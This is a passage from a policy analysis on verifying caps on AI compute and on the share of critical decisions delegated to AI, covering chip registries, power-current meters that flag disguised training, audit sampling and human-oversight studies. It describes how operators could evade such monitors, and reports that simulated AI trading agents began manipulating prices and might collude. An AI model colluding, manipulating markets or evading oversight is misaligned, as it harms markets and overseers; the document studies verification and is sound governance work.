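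Memory provides a second check. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI compares the supply of it with the amount that known chips would use. In the last quarter of 2024, the share going to "other" uses rose to about 38%, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling this memory ahead of US export controls. The comparison resembles the CFC-11 calculation, since an unexplained surplus of memory could be a sign of undeclared chips, though it could also be a stockpile.

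Total AI computing capacity is growing so fast that estimates soon go out of date. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. Growth has probably slowed, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 but has risen only about 2.5-fold a year since then. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

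If the total grew 2.6-fold from 15 million in January 2026, matching Epoch AI's figure for the latest year, it would reach 39 million a year later. If it grew 3.3-fold, it would reach about 50 million. A regulator relying on these estimates to enforce a cap of 45 million could not tell whether the world had exceeded it. The estimates are also based on chips sold, so they include some that have failed and some that are still in warehouses. To enforce a cap on the stock, the regulator would need manufacturers to report exact numbers and owners to report the chips they scrapped.

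Dividing the total by country adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's chip import data, described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, suggest that 72% of the world's AI compute has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used public information on 500 large systems and found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China. If the world total is 15 million H100-equivalents, the two estimates for China differ by 750,000. Some of that difference may come from the dates and types of system covered, but negotiators would probably still argue over it. A chip's location also doesn't show who uses it, since companies rent computing power across borders.

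### Tracking chips and data centres

A regulator with legal powers could do much better than outside analysts. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so it could require them to enter each chip in a registry under a serial number, and require owners to record every sale. Inspectors would then pick chips from the registry at random and ask to see them. They wouldn't need to check many. If 1% of the registered chips had gone missing, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

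chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

To detect a loss of 0.1% with the same confidence, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips. The sample size would be almost the same whether the registry contained a million chips or 50 million. But this method can't find chips that were never in the registry, so inspectors would also have to check the factories' output.

Smuggling shows how many chips can go missing without a registry. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips each matched an H100 and ran at 40% of its rated speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks.

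Smuggling is less of a problem for a cap on the world total. Nvidia records the revenue from a chip whether it ends up in Texas or Shenzhen, so a smuggled chip is still in the global count and is missing only from the count for the country that has it. The greater danger to a global cap is a factory that makes chips without reporting them, as the foam industry's suppliers did with CFC-11.

Once chips are installed, inspectors can look for the buildings that house them. Scher and colleagues would require owners to declare any cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100 chips. The memory criterion would catch systems with modest speed that can still hold a large model. Public information would be a poor substitute for such a rule. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their search of company announcements, news and existing lists captured only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity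 in March 2025.

The European Union has begun registering data centres for other reasons, requiring those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. Pilz and colleagues' figures for xAI's Colossus data centre imply 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 500 kilowatts would supply about 330 chips. This threshold is well above Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 chips, but low enough to include any site that matters for frontier training.

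Large sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state uses. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a large data centre needs rows of fans and chillers, which analysts can count in satellite images to estimate the site's power use. Epoch AI uses estimates for individual sites to track the largest data centre's computing capacity, which has doubled every seven months since 2024.

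However, a site's power use gives only a rough idea of how many chips it has, and the relationship changes over time. Pilz and colleagues found that leading systems' performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, a site that drew a constant 300 megawatts would have 2.4 times as much computing power after three years. Inspectors therefore need to know which chips a site contains. But a small site with sixteen H100 chips uses about 24 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for electric cars, and no satellite image would reveal it.

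### Verified disclosures of how companies use compute

These methods measure how much compute exists, but a limit on capabilities R&D also requires knowing how companies use it. Larsen and Dean describe in detail how this could work as part of their proposal for a 15% cap, and call the result verified compute allocation disclosures.

Each company would first log every job on its chips. The log would record the chip-hours, chip type, user and time. It would also record the code and data for research jobs, and the model for inference jobs. If a research job started other jobs or AI agents, the log would link to them, so an auditor could follow a chain of automated research from beginning to end. The company would also keep transcripts of conversations, except where it had promised customers not to store them.

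The company would then convert all chip-hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can change the result considerably. Suppose a company serves customers on 100,000 H100 chips and does research on 50,000 newer ones. Research uses 50% of the company's compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, but 60% if each counts as three. Both ratios might be defensible, because a chip's usefulness depends on more than its arithmetic speed. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, argues that comparisons should include memory and the speed of communication between chips. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their ratios, but a regulator should probably set one list for all companies.

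Next, AI systems and people would sort the jobs into capabilities R&D and other work, and the company would estimate how much of its compute was idle. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and short descriptions of about 30 projects outside capabilities R&D. An outside auditor would check the whole disclosure.

The 30 projects would be a random sample, weighted by compute. If companies had mislabelled 20% of the compute in that category, the sample would almost certainly include an example. The chance would be 79% if they had mislabelled 5%, and 26% if they had mislabelled 1%. These odds assume that the descriptions are honest and that a reader would recognise a capabilities project. Still, checking 30 short descriptions every two weeks would make large-scale mislabelling risky.

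Larsen and Dean suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 law requires, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with serious penalties for false statements. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, since chief executives and boards would want to be sure they weren't lying. They acknowledge that executives might still deceive the auditor, or staff might deceive the executives.

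*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) says an audit of this kind has to establish that the company uses the compute auditors can see as it claims, and that it has no compute they can't see. A perfect log of the company's declared chips would be useless if it did its research on undeclared ones.

Cloud companies could help with the second problem. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. An auditor could compare a developer's log with its suppliers' bills, much as the Ozone Secretariat can compare one country's reported exports with another's imports. The suppliers are not entirely independent, because some have invested heavily in the developers they serve. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes outside estimates of how much compute each leading developer uses, which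 could provide a further check. A share cap requires an accurate total. Under a 15% limit, a company that had 2 million H100-equivalents but claimed 2.4 million could use 360,000 for capabilities R&D instead of 300,000.

### What a 6% error would mean

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method would not withstand a determined attempt to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. This is their own estimate, not an error rate measured in real audits, and its importance depends on what the 6% refers to. It could mean six percentage points of the company's total compute, or 6% of the reported research figure. For a company with 2 million H100-equivalents that reports exactly 15%, the difference is large:

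| | Six percentage points of total compute | 6% of the research figure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest true share of capabilities R&D | 21% | 15.9% |
| Most compute it could be using for such research | 420,000 | 318,000 |
| Highest reported share that would guarantee a true share of 15% or less | 9% | About 14.1% |

An error of six percentage points would let a company do 40% more research than the cap allows, whereas an error of 6% of the research figure would matter little. If progress depends on the square root of research compute, as *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes, the extra compute would speed up the company's research by about 18%, so the cap would still slow research considerably. The same error would matter more under a tighter limit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' proposal would leave companies at most 5% of their compute for private research and other work, which is less than the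 error itself.

A regulator could allow for the error by requiring companies to report no more than 9%. But an honest company would then lose two-fifths of the research it was entitled to, while a dishonest one could continue at 15%. It may be better to accept a somewhat higher true share and spend the money on audits.

Frequent reports would help with random errors, which would largely cancel out over the 26 disclosures in a year and leave the annual average off by little more than one percentage point. But deliberate errors would all go in the same direction, so the average would be as wrong as each report.

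### Why research is harder to classify than chips are to count

Two inspectors who count the chips in the same building should get nearly the same number, but they could easily disagree about whether a job running there counts as capabilities R&D, because this depends on what the company learns from the job and what it does with the results. For example, a team might train a model to notice its own mistakes. That could make the model safer but also better at writing software, and the team may not know in advance which effect will be larger.

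Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think it is impossible to identify exactly which activities end up improving capabilities. They look for a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and that would still slow progress if companies relabelled their work to get around it. In doubtful cases, they would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little, but they would ignore activities that use little compute, whatever their category.

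The simplest definition that meets their requirements would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety research and for customers. If the narrower definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and product development.

Counting too much could lead companies to cancel safety projects, though, because any safety project that counts as capabilities R&D has to compete with new models for a place under the 15% limit. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that accounting rules be practical, hard to game, and avoid discouraging responsible risk management. These aims conflict for research compute, because a generous safety exemption would encourage companies to relabel other research as safety work, and tightening it would discourage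 the work it was meant to protect.

A laboratory can identify CFC-11, a chemical controlled under the Montreal Protocol, in a sample of foam without knowing what the manufacturer intended. A similarly simple test for AI research could limit the number of chips available to a company's researchers and require the chips that serve customers to be kept in separate buildings. Auditors would still have to check that no research took place in those buildings, but they wouldn't have to debate the purpose of each experiment.

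### What inspectors can verify now

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is optimistic, listing the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. A more detailed 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, separates domestic rules from international ones.

IFP thinks enforcement within one country may be feasible today without new technology. A government can demand documents, protect whistleblowers and prosecute executives who lie. Tax authorities check company accounts this way, and these methods would probably be enough for a domestic version of Larsen and Dean's disclosures.

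Rival countries cannot rely on each other's courts. IFP says governments that wanted a reliable agreement now would probably need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns. Such inspections are hard to accept because inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. IFP warns that without better tools, an agreement to "pace" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it, since checking that a data centre is switched off is much easier than checking what it is doing.

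The report describes four kinds of tool that might let inspectors check a data centre without seeing its secrets. Meters could record limited information, such as power use, from which inspectors could infer what kind of work the chips are doing. Secure hardware inside the chips could confirm particular claims about their use. Inspectors could rerun a small random sample of jobs and compare the results with those declared. Or both sides could trust an AI system to examine confidential records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

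None of these is mature, and IFP says that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, even by some optimistic counts. Interest may be wider, since *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on the subject in May. Another obstacle is that an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. IFP wants the US government and industry to pay for test sites, and proposes a competition in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected or for catching others' violations.

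Meters have produced some of the most promising results so far. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing to an AI chip with a coil of wire around the cable, a method that needs no access to the chip's software. In the test, the chip's operator was allowed to run a model or leave the chip idle, but not to train anything. Kimpson recorded the current during permitted work and fitted a statistical model to flag anything that looked different. The statistical model flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals in which the chip was training, including when the training was disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with permitted work, it detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

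The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a million separately monitored chips would produce over 100,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips or ignore brief alarms. Even a meter that could distinguish training from inference would not be enough to check a 15% cap on capabilities R&D, because companies run models both to serve customers and to generate data for training new models, and these two uses may produce much the same meter readings.

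Kimpson found a more serious weakness in the recording of permitted work, which the monitor used as its standard for comparison. If the operator secretly trained a model while the recording was made, the monitor treated training as normal and could miss it later. The meter was accurate, but the operator had supplied the standard, much as the Soviet government supplied the inspectors on its whaling ships. To prevent this, inspectors of AI compute would have to supervise the recording or make one on chips they controlled.

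Another approach uses cryptography. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI, but they couldn't rule out undeclared work on other chips.

For the same reason, even perfect tools inside declared data centres would not be enough without a search for undeclared ones. IFP assigns that search to intelligence agencies, which could combine satellite and infrared images with intercepted communications, informants and records of chip sales. It compares this to how they track nuclear material to support international inspectors. Until the other tools are ready, rival countries could more easily check a limit on the number of chips in large data centres than a limit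 on what those chips do.

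## Capping the share of critical decisions delegated to AI

Since a compute cap would barely restrict the handover of lending or welfare decisions to AI, anyone worried about gradual disempowerment might do better to limit the decisions themselves. The quantity to cap would be the delegation share:

delegation share = decisions of a given class that AI makes ÷ all decisions of that class

If a country's banks decide on 5 million loan applications a year and AI handles 2 million of them, AI's share is 40%. Writing this into law is harder than it looks because drafters could define "decision", "class" and "AI makes" in several reasonable ways, and the same bank's share could be 20% under one definition and 90% under another.

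### What one decision is

A bank's answer to a loan application looks like one decision, but the bank also decides which documents to ask for, how much to lend and at what rate. Suppose AI makes 40 of an organisation's 100 decisions, so its share is 40%. The managers then tell staff to record each of the other 60 as three decisions: checking the file, setting the terms and signing. Staff now make 180 decisions out of 220, and AI's share falls to 18%, although nobody's work has changed. If AI makes a decisions, people make h, and staff record each of theirs as k steps, then:

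share = a ÷ (a + k × h)

An organisation that keeps its own records controls k, so it can meet almost any cap with paperwork.

Splitting can also push the share up unintentionally. *The Mills Review*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in 2026, predicts that retail finance will move from "human-led, episodic financial activity" to continuous services that customers delegate to AI. If 1,000 savers each review their savings once a year, and half of them hand the job to an AI agent that does it daily, the agents will make 182,500 decisions a year and people will make 500. AI's share of decisions will then be 99.7%, though it manages the savings of only half the people.

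The best remedy is to count events that the organisation doesn't control, such as the arrival of an application or the conviction of a defendant, and to count each one once, however many steps follow. Courts and benefit offices already number every case, so they already have a denominator. A ministry that drafts regulations has nothing similar, because there is no obvious way to divide its officials' continuous work into separate decisions.

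Even with numbered cases, an organisation can lower AI's share by adding easy cases to the total. If the staff in the first example also approved 100 routine renewals that nobody would refuse, AI's share would fall from 40% to 20%. The law would have to define which cases belong in the class.

### Which decisions are critical

European law offers two models for defining a critical decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a general test, covering decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU's AI Act uses a list, Annex III, which includes uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, border control and the courts. Inspectors would find a list easier to apply, but a cap would need a separate limit for each kind of decision on it. In a country where courts sentence 50,000 people a year and lenders assess 5 million applications,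 AI could decide every sentence and still make only about 1% of the combined decisions. The Montreal Protocol limits each group of chemicals separately, so a country can't use cuts in one group to offset an excess in another.

Decisions of one kind can still differ greatly in size. Suppose that at one bank, AI decides on 900 household loans of £2,000 each and staff decide on 100 business loans of £500,000 each. Each household loan affects two people and each business loan affects fifty employees.

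| Weight | AI | Staff | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Money lent | £1.8 million | £50 million | 3.5% |
| People affected | 1,800 | 5,000 | 26% |

Gaps of this size occur in real markets. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) studied 100 actively traded shares in nine countries. High-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, accounted for around 60% of orders but only 22% of the value traded, according to WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report*.

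A regulator concerned with financial stability would naturally weight decisions by the money involved. If the concern is human influence, the number of people affected seems a better weight, but someone would have to estimate it for every case, and organisations under the cap would dispute the estimates. In public services, where most cases concern one person or household, an unweighted count of decisions is probably good enough.

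### When a decision counts as delegated

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. According to the law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, an organisation may still automate a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law allows it. Because of these exceptions, Article 22 doesn't limit the total number of automated decisions, and a bank whose customers all consent can automate every loan decision.

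The EU Court of Justice's December 2023 interpretation of "solely" is more useful for a cap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman who then did not get a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision, but the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it (*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*). The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

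The Court relied on what the bank did in practice. The referring German court had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this finding made the score a decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* says human involvement at the bank didn't matter because staff followed the scores for almost all credit decisions.

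Financial regulators use a much wider test for share trading. Under EU law, a trade can count as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any aspect of the order beyond routing it to an exchange or processing it afterwards, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). A fund manager who decides to sell a million shares and lets software choose the timing would be trading algorithmically, even though the manager made the important choice.

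The measured share of decisions delegated to AI can depend more on the test used than on any change in behaviour. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications. Software decides 20 by itself and scores another 70, and staff follow those scores almost every time. Staff decide the last 10 without a score, but software then sets the interest rate. AI's share is 20% if only fully automated cases count, 90% if scores also count whenever staff draw strongly on them (the SCHUFA approach), and 100% if any software-chosen term is enough. A drafter who wants to protect human influence should prefer the SCHUFA approach, because the 20% figure leaves out most of the software's effect and the 100% figure would hardly change if staff took back the approvals.

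But "draws strongly" is not yet a clear standard. Agreement rates alone can't show whether staff are following a score blindly, because staff who agree with it 97% of the time may be checking carefully and finding that it is usually right.

### Approval in name only

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. Doctors formally made all of those decisions. A cap on the share of decisions delegated to AI would give more organisations a reason to work like this, because hiring someone to click "approve" would be the cheapest way to comply.

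To make human oversight effective, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. None of this is in force yet. The EU moved the date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*).

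It is doubtful that people can do what Article 14 expects of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't perform the checks these policies rely on, and that requiring the checks anyway helps governments justify using flawed software. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the proposed oversight works.

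A later experiment shows how badly human review can fail. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 main cases. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. These trained specialists examined the scans themselves, so a clerk who sees little more than a score may do worse.

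Gaudeul and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested people in jobs closer to those the AI Act covers. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, including civil servants. It found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert. That makes the problem look less specific to AI, although it doesn't show that people are good at spotting bad advice from either source. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines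 a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had corrupted some risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the corrupted scores than the correct ones. They also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form their own view.

Financial companies have also complained about the limits of human review. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down* that industry participants told the Bank of England their usual control methods were under strain as AI agents moved into core processes. According to an international survey of the financial sector, summarised in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, manual oversight is a poor fit for AI, and errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated.

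A regulator could measure real oversight by borrowing the radiology researchers' method. Inspectors would slip a few wrong recommendations into the queue and see how many the reviewers caught, and would correct those cases before they affected anyone. The result could adjust the share:

adjusted share = fully automated share + reviewed share × (1 − fraction of planted errors caught)

The bank automates 20% of its applications and has staff review scores for another 70%. If staff catch 30% of the planted errors, they miss 70%, so the bank's adjusted share is 20% + 70% × 0.7 = 69%. If they catch 90%, it is 27%. The index is rough, and reviewers may pay more attention when they suspect a test. But a bank could lower its figure only by making the review work better, which a simple count of approvals doesn't require.

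### What companies and regulators measure now

The closest existing figure to a delegation share comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

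Those two figures can be combined into a single share only if we know how many decisions of each kind there were. If a session has 10 planning and 10 execution decisions, the averages imply that AI makes 3 + 8 = 11 of 20, or 55%. If the model that reads the transcript divides the same execution work into 90 decisions, AI makes 3 + 72 = 75 of 100, or 75%. The study also leaves out sessions with no person at the keyboard. Anthropic describes these as a substantial share of activity, and AI presumably makes more of the decisions in them.

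Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a broader study, examined 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through other software, such as running a program or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent may need one tool call to approve a refund and fifty to fix a spelling mistake across a website, so the number of tool calls is a poor measure of how many significant decisions AI makes. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and all came from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic also can't see whether someone reviews the results later.

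The same study shows how the share might rise as users gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had changed how they supervised the agent, and a measure that counted only approvals would not have captured this change.

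Financial regulators mostly measure AI use by counting companies. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA, received 196 responses, 105 of which included answers to the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 companies had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. For each of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers, at most 9% used agents or planned to within a year. A company with one autonomous agent counts the same as a company with a thousand, so these figures could stay constant while the number of decisions made by agents rose a hundredfold.

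The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 2% of AI use cases had fully autonomous decision-making. Comparing this with the similar figure from the survey two years later doesn't show whether autonomy grew, because the 2024 figure is a share of AI uses and the later one is a share of companies.

International bodies face the same gap. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) proposes indicators such as the share of institutions that use AI for each purpose, how many rely on each widely used model, and how much autonomy models have in important markets, but none of these counts decisions. The Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that fewer than half collected data every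 year and none more often. A regulator with annual data might learn of a breach a year after it began.

Share trading has the longest record of delegation, and it shows that the effect of a cap depends heavily on what counts as AI. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* put high-frequency trading at just over half of US share volume and 24% to 43% of Europe's. The European range is wide largely because there are different ways of identifying these traders. Investment managers now send nearly 40% of their orders through algorithms, according to the research firm Coalition Greenwich. Yet JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Both can be true because many trading algorithms follow fixed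 rules or carry out a decision that a person has already made. A cap on "AI" decisions would therefore exclude most of these algorithms, whereas a cap on all automated decisions would have been exceeded long ago.

The usual metrics for automation in AI research describe tasks. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which AI automates over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. If the remaining tasks included choosing which models to build and whether to release them, people would still hold most of the influence, but those tasks might equally consist of moving equipment around a data centre. IFP distinguishes software engineering from "research taste", which means judging which experiments are worth running, and finds clearer evidence of automation in engineering. Measuring the share of decisions delegated to AI would require data on research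 taste above all. IFP wants companies to publish information on automation trends, and they could include the proportion of experiments that AI chose and nobody reviewed.

Inspectors may be able to learn part of what they need without watching any decisions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from the code that controls it, which is cheaper and safer than running the agent. This would show whether an agent can act without approval, but not how often it does.

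### Whether the share tracks the harm

Two hospitals could delegate the same share of decisions to AI and face very different risks if one uses it to book appointments, which anyone can change, and the other uses it to decide which patients doctors take off life support. If losing influence means losing the ability to change course, a few irreversible decisions matter more than many reversible ones. In Anthropic's sample, about 8,000 tool calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, and a cap on the overall share would have counted them the same as the other 990,000.

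The number of different models matters as well. Suppose ten lenders each let AI decide 40% of their applications, and each model has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. With the same 40% share delegated, the chance that all ten lenders fail in the same year is 5% if they all use one model, but about one in ten trillion if each has its own model and the faults are independent.

The Bank of England has been more concerned with this second kind of risk than with the share. In November 2026, its Financial Policy Committee considered what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Jonathan Hall, a committee member, warned that trading agents could also collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). They might not need to communicate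 to do so. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which trading programs began manipulating prices just by reacting to one another. There is little evidence from real markets, and the Financial Stability Board noted in 2025 that nobody had a direct measure of how AI models interact. A lower share of AI trading would probably reduce such effects, but so would using more varied models at the same share.

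Leaving people a share of the work may not keep them able to take over the rest if they have grown used to AI help with it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. In procedures without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not a randomised trial, so some other change may explain the drop. But the doctors' skill seems to have declined even though they were still doing some procedures without AI.

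Unlike the alternatives, a share reflects people's power to stop an institution by refusing to cooperate. They have that power if the institution needs them for half of its decisions, but not if it needs them for none. Their power depends fairly directly on the proportion, provided they are hard to replace and the software can't quickly take over their cases. To keep the second condition true, a cap would have to stop organisations from building up idle AI capacity that they could switch on during a strike.

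### Narrower rules

Each of these harms has a rule that targets it more directly than an economy-wide share would:

| Rule | What inspectors check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Only people may make certain decisions | Whether AI made even one | People who follow AI advice without question |
| No model may handle more than a quarter of a sector's cases | Which model handled each case | Different products built on the same underlying model |
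| Organisations must be able to operate without AI | A drill with the AI switched off | Influence that people lose while the AI is running |
| AI may handle at most a set share of one sector's cases | Case records and planted errors | Differences in importance between cases |

The best-known decision reserved for humans is the use of nuclear weapons, which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 should stay under human control. Such a rule caps AI's share of decisions at zero, the only cap that doesn't require counting the total number of decisions, because a single delegated decision breaches it. The rule still needs a definition of delegation, since a president with six minutes to respond to an attack that only software has detected may have as little real choice as the staff at SCHUFA's client bank. Human-only rules make sense where a single mistake would be intolerable or where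 it would be unjust for a machine to decide, but they can't cover the millions of ordinary decisions behind diffuse harm.

Limits on dependence can draw on better data. DIGIT reports that three suppliers account for 79% of UK financial companies' cloud and computing relationships, and that outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems the companies consider most important. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of the companies said they had a deep understanding of those systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. The UK already has a scheme for supervising critical suppliers to the financial system, but its powers were "sitting unused" in April 2026, according to the MP who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

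That scheme supervises suppliers but does not limit how many customers they have. To enforce a numerical limit, regulators would have to trace each product back to its underlying model. The Financial Stability Board found that when companies modify an outside supplier's model, some report it as the supplier's and others as their own. If twenty banks reported adapted copies of one model under twenty different names, a limit of 25% per model would not restrict their combined use of it.

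A requirement to be able to operate without AI avoids most of the definitions that a cap would need. Inspectors would pick a day, switch the system off and check whether the office could keep urgent cases moving. British financial regulators already require companies to set the longest disruption customers could tolerate for each important service and to show that they can stay within it. Extending this rule to cover a loss of AI would be a modest step. It would also force organisations to keep trained staff, whatever share of decisions they delegate. However, a drill only tests whether staff can do the work, so an office could pass every year even if its staff had no say in decisions the rest of the time.

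### The best case for a share cap

A share cap is easiest to defend within one service that handles numbered cases of a similar kind, such as applications for disability benefit. To prevent the agency from choosing which cases people decide, the law could require a computer to pick, say, 30% of applications at random as they arrive and send them to staff who see no AI score or recommendation. AI could handle up to the remaining 70%, with or without review, and inspectors could check this cap from the assignment log.

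Random assignment removes several of the problems. Because the unit is an application, the agency can't improve its figures by splitting decisions. Nor can it do so by giving staff only the easy applications. Nominal approval matters much less, because staff in the human group have no recommendation to approve. Staff also get regular practice on the full range of cases, though the Polish study suggests that they should spend whole months on unaided work rather than switch back and forth.

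Comparing the two groups would also test the AI continuously. Suppose the agency receives 200,000 applications a year, so people decide 60,000 and AI decides 140,000. If people approve half of theirs, random variation would rarely make the two approval rates differ by more than half a percentage point. A gap of one point would strongly suggest that AI and people were applying the rules differently. An agency that had automated every decision would have no human group to compare with.

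Unlike the compute caps, this number also has a practical basis. An agency can work out what share of its applications would be too urgent to wait if its AI failed. If that share is 30%, the agency needs enough practised staff to decide 30% of its normal workload. At three hours per application, 60,000 applications a year take 180,000 hours, or about 113 full-time caseworkers. Legislators can defend and revise a cap set this way, although it isn't a measured danger point.

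The cap would cause more mistakes wherever AI decides more accurately than people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. If AI made the wrong decision on 5% of benefit applications and staff did so on 8%, reserving 60,000 applications a year for staff would cause 1,800 extra mistakes. Some applicants would reasonably ask why a lottery had given them the less accurate decision. A right to have the other method reconsider a refusal would help, although applicants who used it would make the two groups harder to compare.

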